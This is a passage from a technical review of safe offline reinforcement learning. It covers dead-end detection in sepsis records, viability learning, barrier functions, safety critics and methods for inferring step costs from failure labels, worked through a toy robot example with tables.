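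### The smallest possible chance of failure

Fatemi and colleagues get the label from an ordinary value function with an unusual reward. A step that enters a failed terminal state earns −1, and every other step earns 0, including one that reaches the goal. With no discounting, a failed episode totals −1 and any other episode totals 0, so the expected total is the probability of failure with a minus sign. Write $r_D$ for this reward and $Q_D^*$ for the value when every later action is the best available:

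$$Q_D^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\left[r_D(s,a,s')+\max_{a'}Q_D^*(s',a')\right]$$

"Best" here means least likely to fail, so $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the smallest probability of failure that any policy could achieve after taking $a$ in $s$. A state is a dead-end exactly when all its actions have value −1.

Both actions in the skid lead straight to a crash, so each is worth −1. "Fast" on the ramp reaches the goal half the time and the skid half the time, so it is worth $0.5\times0+0.5\times(-1)=-0.5$. "Slow" is worth 0. The best value on the ramp is therefore 0, so "go" is also worth 0.

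| Step | Behaviour policy's value, from the log | $Q_D^*$, from the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| start, go | −0.3 | 0 |
| start, shortcut | no data | −1 |
| ramp, slow | 0 | 0 |
| ramp, fast | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| skid, slow | −1 | −1 |
| skid, fast | no data | −1 |

Among the recorded steps, only "go" differs between the columns.

The lack of discounting matters because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a dead-end 100 steps before the failure would have a value of about −0.37 and would look like a state from which the robot usually escapes.

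Fatemi and his co-authors also prove that the risk $-Q_D^*$ is the sum of three parts. $P_D$ is the chance that the next state is a dead-end, $F_D$ is the chance that it is already a failure, and $M_D$ covers failures that happen later despite the best possible choices. For "fast" on the ramp, the three parts are 0.5, 0 and 0. $M_D$ would matter if, for example, an icy corner sent even a perfectly driven robot into the wall one time in ten. $Q_D^*$ would include that risk even though the corner isn't a dead-end.

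A companion network estimates $Q_R^*$, the greatest possible chance of a good outcome, from a reward of +1 for reaching one. If every episode must end well or badly, $Q_R^*$ equals $1+Q_D^*$, so the companion adds nothing in theory. In practice the two networks make different errors, and the method raises a flag only when both estimates are low. The two quantities can also differ if an episode may never end. For a robot that can only stand still or crash, standing still has no chance of failure and no chance of success.

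### A cap on risky actions

The method turns these values into a limit on any policy:

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If an action leads to a dead-end or an immediate failure at least 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. There is no limit on how often the robot may choose "go" and "slow" on the ramp, but it may choose "fast" at most 50% of the time. In the log it chose "fast" on 60% of trips, so the behaviour policy exceeded the limit.

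This is a weak limit. A robot that drives fast on half its trips satisfies it but crashes on 25% of all trips, even though it always has a risk-free alternative. With a budget of 0.1, the constrained approach described earlier allows fast driving on only one trip in five.

Sometimes no policy can obey the limit. In the skid both caps are 0, but the robot still has to act. The same problem can arise outside dead-ends. If a state has two actions and each carries a 60% risk, the caps are 40% each, which add up to less than the required 100%. With 25 actions this happens only when the average risk exceeds 96%, so it would rarely occur in the hospital application below. Still, the values seem more useful for ranking which actions to avoid than for deciding how often to take them.

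### One untried action in the skid

Computing the true values above requires knowing what every action does. In a table learned from the log, the entries for "fast" in the skid and for the shortcut keep their initial values, as they did in ordinary Q-learning.

| Starting value | skid, fast | Best value in the skid | ramp, fast | start, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

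With a starting value of 0, the untried action looks like a sure escape, so the dead-end goes undetected. Driving fast on the ramp then appears perfectly safe, and "slow" in the skid is the only action blamed for the failure. Labelling only the last step of each failed episode gives the same result.

A starting value of −1 gives the right answer everywhere in the robot's world, but partly by luck. If speeding up in the skid restored the robot's grip, the skid would not be a dead-end, and the true value of "fast" on the ramp would be 0. The table would still show −0.5, because the ten recorded episodes would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the log which case is true.

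Fatemi and colleagues note that a pessimistic starting value may raise false alarms, because every untried pair then counts as a dead-end. They also note that neural networks tend to overestimate values, which here means missing real dead-ends.

They also argue that dead-ends should be easier to learn than a good policy. Every state that follows a dead-end is another dead-end or a failure, so a dead-end's value doesn't depend on the rest of the environment. They prove that the cap above still works when only the dead-ends have accurate values, provided the remaining errors are pessimistic. For the robot, the estimated value of the untried action in the skid therefore has to be either accurate or too pessimistic.

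### Dead-ends among sepsis patients

The main test used data from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis in the MIMIC-III database, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay, up to 72 hours long, into four-hour steps. An action is one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarises the patient's history as a state, and two others estimate $Q_D^*$ and $Q_R^*$. The results come from the 20% of patients not used for training.

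They changed the definition of a dead-end in two ways because their estimates were imperfect. First, they judged a state by the median value of its 25 treatments instead of the best one, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Second, they chose the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms and misses. A red flag requires a $Q_D$ of about −0.25 or lower and a $Q_R$ of about 0.75 or lower, and a more sensitive yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85.

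A red flag therefore means something much weaker than "death is now certain". On the ramp, the robot's true values are 0 and −0.5, with a median of −0.25, and the companion's median is 0.75, so the ramp is exactly at both red thresholds. At the start, the medians are −0.5 and 0.5, so the robot is clearly flagged red, although it can still stay safe by choosing "go" and then "slow". The median does unusually badly with only two actions, but the same problem can occur with more. A patient for whom most treatments are deadly and a few would work could be flagged red without being in a dead-end.

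The table gives the percentage of patients with a red flag at each time, counted back from the end of the record. A treatment flag concerns the treatment the patient received.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flag, died | Treatment flag, survived | State flag, died | State flag, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
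| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

False alarms are rare, but survivors outnumber the dead by more than nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate flags many survivors. If the same share of both groups stayed for at least 24 hours, about one in three patients with a flagged treatment at that point survived, as did about one in twelve with a flagged state. Each of those survivors is evidence that the patient's state was not a dead-end.

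Most of the patients who died had no red flag, even four hours before death. Either their deaths were still avoidable then or the networks failed to detect the danger, and the records don't show which.

### Does predicting death show that it was unavoidable?

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that dead-ends exist in the clinical data. As evidence, they report that 32.6% of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for about eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors. They also cite doctors' and nurses' notes, which describe failing blood pressure and discussions about moving to comfort care around the times when the estimates were low.

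A plain mortality predictor would pass both of these tests. It would learn which patients die under the treatment doctors usually give, just as the behaviour policy's value for "go" predicts crashes under the robot's usual driving. Showing that death was unavoidable also requires evidence that the other treatments would have failed, and that evidence is missing for treatments doctors rarely gave to similar patients. Even knowing exactly what all 25 treatments would do could not show that death was unavoidable, because they cover only fluids and vasopressors and leave out options such as antibiotics and surgery.

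The strongest evidence comes from comparing patients around the time of their first flag, red or yellow. The comparison included 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after. The two groups had similar estimated values and scores on a standard measure of organ failure until the flag, then diverged. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as fluid and vasopressor doses rose sharply. The treatments given also had clearly lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 treatments.

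Fatemi and his co-authors take this as a sign that better treatments were available and that treatment may have pushed some patients into dead-ends. But two groups of patients with similar scores can still differ, and doctors may have raised the doses because they saw a decline coming. The "best five" are the treatments to which the network being tested assigns the highest values, so they probably include some whose values it overestimates.

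A small grid world called Life-Gate provides a cleaner test because its true dead-ends are known. They are the squares that push the player towards a "death gate" whatever it does. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated nearly all of them from the other squares. But the learner could try every action in Life-Gate, which it can't do with hospital records.

The researchers acknowledge that they trained the networks without the usual protections for offline learning, so the networks probably extrapolate to treatments with little data. They also acknowledge that nobody had checked the flags against another hospital's records or asked clinicians to review the treatments to avoid. They warn against interpreting a red flag as a mathematical dead-end, and against ever using one alone to withhold treatment.

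### Warning before the dead-end

A flag that appears only once death is certain comes too late to help. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim for earlier warnings. Their networks estimate a whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and they then average only the worst share $\alpha$ of it, a quantity called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It can't be higher than the ordinary average, so

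$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)\ \ge\ -Q_D(s,a)$$

and replacing $Q_D$ with CVaR in the cap on risky actions only makes the cap stricter. They also add the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which makes rarely tried treatments look more dangerous, much as a starting value of −1 does in the robot's table.

If the distributions were exact, CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ could not distinguish between failure probabilities of 0.1 or more. An undiscounted episode scores either −1 or 0, so for a failure probability of $p$, the worst tenth of outcomes averages $-p/0.1$ when $p$ is below 0.1 and −1 otherwise. "Fast" on the ramp would score −1, the same as the skid, and so would an action that fails one time in ten. Any distinction among these risks has to come from the networks' approximations.

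Killian and colleagues tested their method on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital, of whom 836 died. The method raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. But it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so part of the gain came from flagging everyone sooner.

A fairer comparison is the area under the ROC curve for telling patients who died from survivors, because it covers all possible thresholds.

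| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate (original method) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Distribution | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The penalty alone produced most of the improvement. This suggests that much of the problem with the original networks was that they overestimated the value of rarely tried treatments.

In Life-Gate, the new method warned three steps earlier on average, before the player entered the dead-end region. The original warned only once the player was well inside it. The original was closer to correct by the strict definition, since a state the player can still escape isn't a dead-end. Early warning is more useful to a doctor, but it means giving up the claim that the labelled state is a dead-end. Killian and his co-authors say they make no causal claims about the treatments.

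### Finding the states that can stay safe

Control theory finds the same boundary by identifying the states from which a system can avoid failure indefinitely. These states are called *viable* or, in many papers, *feasible*. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the standard way to compute them when the equations of motion are known. It usually works on a grid of states, which requires much more computation as the number of variables grows.

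A state is a dead-end if failure is certain from it, and viable if some policy is certain to avoid failure. The icy corner is neither, because it carries an unavoidable 10% risk. Irpan and colleagues, whose method appeared in the previous section, use "feasible" more loosely, for any step after which success is still possible, so they would include the corner.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn viable states from recorded steps, without equations of motion. Their starting point is an old recursion. Let $\mathcal{K}_0$ be all states that aren't themselves failures. Then repeatedly remove every state that has no action leading back into the current set with certainty:

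$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1}=\{s\in\mathcal{K}_k:\ \text{some action leads into }\mathcal{K}_k\text{ with probability 1}\}$$

After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which the system can stay safe for $k$ more steps. The sets never grow, and under mild conditions they converge to the set of viable states.

For the robot, $\mathcal{K}_0$ contains everything except "crash". The first round removes the skid, because both of its actions lead to the crash. The ramp stays because of "slow", and the start stays because of "go". Nothing changes after that. If the skid lasted five steps, the recursion would remove one step per round and then stop at the ramp. Unlike a fixed window, this method doesn't require anyone to guess how far back from the failure to mark.

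With only a log, the learner can't check whether some action leads back into the set. Wang and Zhang replace that check with a target for each recorded step, so the recursion never evaluates an unrecorded action. The target is 1 if the step caused no violation and its next state was in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. A network learns the probability of a 1 in each state, averaged over the recorded actions, and the state stays in the set if the estimate is at least $p_{\min}$, which they set to 0.1.

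These targets stay at 0 or 1 no matter how many rounds the recursion runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, by contrast, the signal from a violation 300 steps away shrinks to about 5% of its original size, and a small network error can cancel it.

A wrongly removed state can never return, and removing it may cause states that lead to it to be removed too. As a safeguard, the method keeps a recorded state in round $k$ if at least $k$ safe steps follow it in the log.

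A separate network then scores each action by the probability that it leads safely into the final set, and actions scoring 0.99 or more pass. On the robot's log, "go" and "slow" on the ramp score 1 and pass. "Fast" scores 0.5 and fails, and "slow" in the skid also fails. This is the first method so far that classifies all four recorded steps sensibly. The shortcut's score is still not based on any data. The method excludes the skid because no recorded action there worked, so it would also exclude the skid in the world where speeding up restores the robot's grip.

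### What the recovery theorem requires

Wang and Zhang prove that the recursion can recover viable states from a log under certain conditions. Take a set $\mathcal{C}$ of states without violations, and suppose that in every one of them the behaviour policy chose an action that stayed safely inside $\mathcal{C}$ with probability at least $\alpha$. Suppose also that the network's estimates are never more than $\varepsilon_-$ too low or $\varepsilon_+$ too high. If

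$$\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-$$

then the learned set contains all of $\mathcal{C}$, and in the limit it contains no state that isn't viable. With errors of up to 0.05 and $\alpha=0.2$, for instance, any $p_{\min}$ above 0.05 and up to 0.15 will work.

The condition on $\alpha$ is a coverage requirement, meaning that the behaviour policy must have taken a safe way out reasonably often in every state of $\mathcal{C}$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a viable state will be kept if its only safe way out was an action the behaviour policy rarely took.

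The method also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is false on a wet ramp. Suppose that "slow" in the skid succeeded one time in five. A fifth of the recorded targets there would be 1, and that fraction is above $p_{\min}$, so the skid would stay in the set. "Fast" on the ramp would then lead into the set every time and pass with a perfect score, despite crashing on 40% of trips. The method treats a lucky outcome as one the agent could have chosen, and raising $p_{\min}$ would only partly help.

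The most direct test used a Dubins car, a simple model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a round obstacle. Because the car's equations are known, Wang and Zhang could compute the viable states on a fine grid and compare the learned sets with them. They measured overlap as the area both sets share divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

| Method | Overlap with the computed set | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
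|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FVI, given the equations of motion | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% |
| FISOR, trained on the same log | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% |

FISOR is an earlier offline method that learns discounted safety values. It erred only on the side of caution, so a designer who worries mainly about crashes might prefer it despite its smaller overlap. FVI was about as accurate as the new method but took 65 times as long to train.

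The car moves deterministically, and its 200,000 recorded steps used random steering from starting points spread across the space, with extra ones near the obstacle. Few real logs are this favourable, so the experiment shows that the recursion works when the theorem's conditions roughly hold.

Wang and Zhang then tried the method on 17 robot and driving tasks from the DSRL benchmark. The policy imitates recorded trajectories with high reward and low cost, and the action scores filter the actions it proposes. If a proposed action fails the filter, the robot takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost. The method stayed within the cost limit on every task, and its average cost was 3–4% of the limit. FISOR exceeded the limit on one task and earned lower rewards on average.

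Imitation alone, without the filter, earned even higher rewards on the eight robot tasks, with an average cost close to the limit. Choosing good trajectories to copy therefore explains much of the result, and the filter removed most of the remaining cost. DSRL also supplies a cost for every step, while a log of endings does not. In principle the recursion needs only a record of which steps led to a failure, but these results don't show how well it would work with that alone.

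### Margins, and failures that are far away

Other methods ask how close a trajectory comes to failure. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, start from a safety margin $\ell(x)$ for each state $x$, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative inside it. They define a *barrier function* $B$ as the smallest margin on the best available path:

$$B(x)=\min\{\ell(x),\ \max_u B(x')\}$$

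where $u$ is the action and $x'$ the next state. The state is safe if $B(x)\ge0$.

Taking the maximum over actions causes the usual problem with unrecorded ones. Averaging over recorded actions instead avoids this, but the barrier then describes the behaviour policy and marks too many states as unsafe, as the value of −0.3 did for "go". Tayal and colleagues compromise with *expectile regression*, which penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. On the ramp, seven recorded trips in ten ended well. If a good ending scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the ordinary average is 0.7, the 0.9 expectile is about 0.95, and higher expectiles approach the best recorded outcome. A very high setting is risky when chance plays a large part, because it gives lucky results too much weight.

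In a collision-avoidance task with a Dubins car, plain imitation of the data was safe in 48.9% of episodes. Adding a filter based on the learned barrier raised this to 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. Tayal and his co-authors caution that the barrier isn't a verified guarantee, because errors in the network or in the learned model of the car can break it. The method also requires a margin, which a distance sensor can supply for a car but a hospital's record of who died can't.

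In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) need to know only whether each step had a cost. Their method, FOCAL, scores a violation as 25 and any other state as −1. It learns a discounted estimate of the worst score ahead, again favouring the best recorded actions. A state counts as feasible if the estimate is 0 or lower.

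Discounting limits how far ahead the method can detect a violation. If a violation is certain in $n$ steps, the exact value is $26\gamma^n-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this stays above 0 for up to 324 steps, so a dead-end further than 324 steps from its failure would count as feasible. If a violation scored 1 instead of 25, the limit would be 68 steps, so the choice of 25 matters a good deal for slow failures.

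FOCAL uses its labels to determine what the policy learns. In feasible states, the policy learns to earn more reward while staying near the recorded actions. In infeasible states, it learns to reduce the violation, which makes sense if some crashes are worse than others. Keswani and colleagues leave out recorded actions that seem unsafe in states that seem feasible, so the policy never copies a step like "fast" on the ramp. They report that FOCAL met the cost limit on every DSRL task they tried.

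### Critics that judge one policy

Many safe-learning systems use a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of failure and blocks an action when that chance is too high. Whether it identifies dead-ends depends on which policy's future actions the estimate is based on.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a critic to estimate the risk that the policy being trained will fail. They reverse the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning so that the critic overestimates the risk of the policy's preferred actions. The robot samples actions until it finds one below a risk threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky one. They report up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods for safe exploration.

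This suits a robot that is still learning, because its own mistakes are a source of danger. But it can label states unsafe that a better policy would handle easily. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to use them. They train a separate *recovery policy* solely for safety, and their critic estimates risk assuming that this policy takes over after the next action.

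Suppose a critic trained on the robot's log blocks any action with a risk above 0.2. Under the behaviour policy, "go" has a risk of 0.3, so the critic blocks it and leaves the robot with only the shortcut. Under the safest policy, "go" has a risk of 0 and "fast" has a risk of 0.5, so the critic blocks only "fast". Zhang and colleagues prove that, at the same threshold, a critic of the safest policy permits every action that a critic of the task policy permits, and possibly more.

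They trained the critic and the recovery policy on two million recorded steps in simulated navigation tasks. Half came from a learner that ignored safety. Its failures were too similar, so the other half came from random actions. They then kept only the 100 steps before each violation. Unlike the windows in the previous section, this window selects training data and doesn't assign labels, so a harmless step inside it can still get a low risk. But it can discard evidence that a safe alternative existed. In the robot's log, it would keep the three crashes and delete every trip on which the robot took the ramp slowly.

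The task policy then learned by trial and error, with the recovery policy taking over whenever the critic flagged a risk. In one task, the robot earned an average reward of 14.1, compared with 1.2 when using a critic that evaluated the task policy, and it had violations in 3.5% of test episodes instead of 7.8%. Across all five tasks, the violation rate was lower than with that other critic in three and higher in two.

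A smaller experiment is more relevant to a fixed log. Zhang and his co-authors took task policies trained entirely offline and added the critic and recovery policy without further training. In the same navigation task, violations fell from 76% of episodes to 4%, while the reward fell from 12.7 to 9.9. In a harder task with a simulated car, violations fell from 94% to about 12%.

The recovery policy may also choose an action that the log doesn't contain. Zhang and his co-authors argue that an unknown action is better than one known to end badly, and a version restricted to recorded actions was unsafe. In the skid, the robot would try driving fast. It would still crash, but "slow" had crashed every time, so the outcome would be no worse. On the ramp, where the robot can still avoid the skid, it makes sense to assume that the same untried action would fail.

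## Inferring how much each step contributed to a failure

A failure often builds up over many steps, and neither a copied outcome nor a dead-end label shows how much each step contributed. Another group of methods tries to estimate these contributions by fitting a model that predicts a trajectory's outcome from its steps. In principle, these methods need only one outcome label per trajectory, because the same steps appear in many trajectories and the model can learn which ones tend to be associated with failure.

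The methods differ in how they relate the scores of individual steps to the outcome. Some add the scores, some multiply them, and others only require them to be higher in failed trajectories than in the rest. In the robot's log, how the blame for the same crash is divided among the steps depends on which method is used.

### Charging each step for the rise in predicted failure

Gelo and colleagues start from a log in which a monitor stopped each unsafe episode at its first violation. Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), trains a network with memory to predict the cost $C(\tau)$ of an episode, which is 1 if the monitor stopped it and 0 otherwise. The network reads the episode one step at a time, so it gives a running prediction $\hat{C}_t$ after each step. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

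$$\tilde{c}_t=\hat{C}_t-\hat{C}_{t-1}+\delta_t$$

The prediction before the first step counts as 0. The correction $\delta_t$ is 0 except at the last step $T$, where it equals $C(\tau)-\hat{C}_T$, the error in the network's final prediction. When we add up the costs of an episode, the predictions cancel, leaving only $C(\tau)$.

This technique is called *return decomposition*. RUDDER, the earlier method that RCI builds on, uses it to spread a delayed reward over the steps that made the reward predictable.

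Suppose the running predictions equal the failure rates in the robot's log. The prediction is then 0.3 after "go", 0.5 after "fast", 0 after "slow" on the ramp, and 1 after "slow" in the skid.

| Step | Crashed trip | Fast trip that reached the goal | Slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, go | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ramp, fast | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| ramp, slow | | | −0.3 |
| skid, slow | 0.5 | | |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

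On a fast trip that reached the goal, "fast" starts with a cost of 0.2, and the correction subtracts 0.5. So the same action in the same state has a cost of 0.2 on three trips and −0.3 on three others, or −0.05 on average. "Go" has a cost of 0.3 every time. Anyone who read these costs as step labels would conclude that leaving the start is far more dangerous than driving fast down a wet ramp.

The network may not learn these failure rates. The training loss, as the paper writes it, compares only the prediction at the end of an episode with the outcome. "Go, fast" is a complete episode on three trips, all of them successful, so this loss alone would push the prediction after "fast" towards 0. Each crash would then be attributed entirely to the skid, and the contribution assigned to "fast" would cancel the one assigned to "go". To learn failure rates, the network also has to be trained on unfinished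 episodes.

### What the equivalence theorem leaves open

Gelo and his co-authors prove that redistributing the costs doesn't change any policy's expected total cost. It therefore doesn't change which policies stay within the budget, which policy is best, or the value of the weighted objective $R-\lambda C$ for any $\lambda$.

The theorem guarantees correct totals but not correct costs for individual steps. The correction makes the totals match however bad the network's predictions are, so even an untrained network satisfies the theorem, as does a rule that attributes every crash to "go". The paper acknowledges that prediction errors can put costs on the wrong steps.

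It also counts costs without discounting, whereas the policy learner in the experiments discounts them, so earlier costs count for more. In long episodes, moving costs earlier can therefore change which policies stay within the budget.

Raw stop signals give the cost critic, the network that estimates future cost, only zeros to learn from until the last step of an episode. Redistributing the costs provides a training signal at earlier steps.

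Redistributing the costs in this way doesn't change how an accurate critic ranks the actions in a state. From any step onwards, the redistributed costs add up to the outcome minus the prediction just before that step. On the ramp, that prediction is 0.3 whichever action the robot takes. The critic's value for "fast" is therefore $0.5-0.3=0.2$, and its value for "slow" is $0-0.3=-0.3$. The difference is 0.5, the same as with the raw crash labels. A value function that adds up the costs can therefore lead to the right choice even when the individual costs are misleading.

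### Tests on a simulated highway and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues used learners that optimised for reward but not for safety to generate 5,000 episodes for each of two simulated tasks, driving on a highway and reaching with a robot arm. For the main driving result, they used an equal mixture of these episodes and random driving. An automatic check stopped an episode when the car came within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle or the arm entered a forbidden sphere.

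RCI was compared with a policy that ignored safety, a policy trained on the raw stop signals, and a classifier called Hazard. Every version used the same offline learner, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

Hazard adds the predicted probability that a step belongs to an unsafe trajectory to the predicted probability that it is the stopping point. If both predictions matched the frequencies in the robot's log, "slow" on the ramp would score 0, "go" 0.3, "fast" 0.5 and "slow" in the skid 2. These scores rank single steps better than RCI's costs do. But they would total 2.8 for a crashed trip and 0.8 for a fast trip that reached the goal, so a budget on the total would no longer correspond to a crash rate.

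The paper reports that RCI cut violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway task, its reward didn't differ significantly from that of the policy that ignored safety ($p=0.35$), but with only five training runs per method, the test could easily miss a real loss of reward.

The researchers also tested two kinds of labelling error in the highway experiments. They either moved each stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction or flipped the labels of a random 20% of trajectories, placing the false stops at random times. Violations rose less for RCI than for Hazard or the raw signals. RCI also kept its advantage when all the data came from random driving, and when all of it came from the reward-seeking learners.

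Two features of the set-up probably helped every method. The danger could be identified from a single state, because each recorded state includes the positions of nearby vehicles. The researchers also tried five budgets for each method, trained three policies per setting and reported results for the policy with the fewest violations. Choosing a policy that way seems to require trial runs, which are harmless in a simulator but could harm patients in a hospital.

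### Multiplying the chances of staying safe

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, estimate the probability that an episode has not yet broken its safety limit. They write it as a product with one factor per step:

$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation by step }t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}q_k,\qquad 0\le q_k\le 1$$

A factor near 1 means the step hardly changed the estimate, and a factor near 0 means the step made a violation much more likely. The product can never rise, which matches the assumption that nothing done later can undo a violation. A network with memory produces the factors, and training fits the product to the labels with the standard cross-entropy loss.

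In the robot's log, seven trips ended well. Together they contain "go", "slow" on the ramp and "fast", so the best-fitting factor for each of these is 1. Only the skid can then explain the crashes, so its factor is 0. These values fit all ten labels perfectly, but they assign no blame to "fast", even though that choice led to the skid.

TraCeS turns each factor into a cost of $-\log q_k$, capped at 7 because the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The skid therefore has a cost of 7 and every other step has a cost of 0. These costs equal the raw crash label multiplied by 7, so "fast" is penalised only when a value function propagates the skid's cost back to earlier steps. Half of the fast trips reach the skid, which gives "fast" an expected future cost of 3.5, compared with 0 for "slow".

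The designer chooses the share $d$ of episodes that should be acceptable, and the budget for the total cost is $-\log d$. With $d=0.9$, the budget is about 0.105. At a cost of 7 per crash, the robot may crash on only 1.5% of its trips, although the designer would have accepted 10%. It may drive fast on about 3% of trips instead of 20%. The limits are stricter because TraCeS constrains the average of a logarithm, which is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The constraint is therefore always at least as strict as the designer's target.

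The factors are more useful when an episode continues after its violation, because then the log doesn't show when the violation happened. If a supervisor accepts the first 20 steps of an episode but rejects the first 40, the violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40, and the factors can narrow that range.

In the experiments, a violation meant a total cost above 25, with each step costing 0 or 1. The inferred costs peaked near the step where the total passed 25. The label changed at that step, but the step was no worse than the 25 costly ones before it. Low and colleagues say that their scores are substitutes that are useful for control and do not recover the true costs.

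Two of the researchers, Low and Kumar, had already multiplied step probabilities in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), which counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one stretch of it is unsafe. "Non-Markovian" means that safety may depend on the history as well as the current state. For example, driving fast might be unsafe only when the brakes are hot, and the recorded state might not include brake temperature. Their network keeps a running summary of the episode, which the policy also receives so that it can take the history into account. TraCeS scores the change from one summary to the next and estimates how uncertain each score is.

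### New episodes and frequent labels

TraCeS collects new data during training, so it isn't an offline method. Low and colleagues first trained the estimator on recorded trajectories, where it predicted 89–97% of held-out labels correctly. They then trained the policy in a simulator for up to ten million steps. During this training, the system repeatedly selected the new episodes whose estimated cost was least certain, obtained labels for them and retrained the estimator. As the policy changes, its episodes resemble the original log less and less, and a method limited to a fixed log can't get labels for them.

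The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost stayed at or below 25.

| Method | Information about safety | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | labels only | 12 of 12 |
| Simple network that learns a cost and a limit | labels only | 5 of 12 |
| RLSF | labels and the limit | 7 of 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | true costs and the limit | 7 of 12 |

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner, usually earned more reward than TraCeS. The figures are averages over many episodes, so they don't show what share of episodes broke the limit. On one task TraCeS averaged 24.7, but many individual episodes could still have broken the limit.

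These results also required many labels per episode. The researchers labelled each selected episode every 20 steps on eight of the tasks (50 labels for a 1,000-step episode) and every 5 steps on the other four. In a separate test on four tasks, they gave the estimator one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes. The average cost was within the limit on two tasks (16.6 and 6.2), slightly over it on a third (26.6) and about double the limit on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah (50.8). With frequent labels on about 2,700 episodes, the average cost on HalfCheetah had been 22.4. This separate test is the paper's most relevant experiment on whether one outcome label per episode is enough, and its results are mixed.

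Low and his co-authors also tested the estimator with several rates of wrong labels, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The table shows the average cost, and the cost limit is again 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

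The paper describes the method as robust to moderate noise. This is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the policy exceeded the limit with only one label in twenty wrong. On AntRun the policy stayed close to the limit partly by achieving less, with its reward falling from 494 to 310 at the highest error rate.

In a small test with a human supervisor, the only goal was for HalfCheetah to stay upright for 150 steps. After 100 labelled episodes, policies trained with TraCeS succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 50% for RLSF and 33% for the simple network. Each method had only three training runs, and TraCeS's results varied by 17 points across its runs.

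### At least one risky step

In *multiple-instance learning*, each label belongs to a bag of items instead of a single item. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. A failed trajectory can be treated as a positive bag of steps, since at least one of them was unsafe.

Like Irpan and colleagues' argument about feasible steps, the definition treats every step that appears in a successful trajectory as safe, so only the skid in the robot's log can still count as unsafe. This works well for violations that depend entirely on a single step, such as entering a forbidden area, but poorly for gambles like driving fast on a wet ramp, because one lucky trip is enough to label the action safe permanently.

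Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, apply the rule to segments of a trajectory. Their method, RLSF, gives each step a probability $p_t$ of being safe, and the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of these. In a long segment the product shrinks towards 0, which makes training unstable. They therefore replace the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that all of them are:

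$$1-\prod_t p_t\quad\longrightarrow\quad\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

The replacement amounts to copying the segment's label onto every step in it. As with copied outcomes earlier, the best value of $p_t$ is therefore 1 minus the step's failure rate. RLSF classifies the step as unsafe if $p_t$ is below one half. With whole episodes as segments, "go" scores 0.7 on the robot's log and "fast" scores exactly 0.5, so both count as safe. One more crash would lower "fast" to 3/7 and make it count as unsafe.

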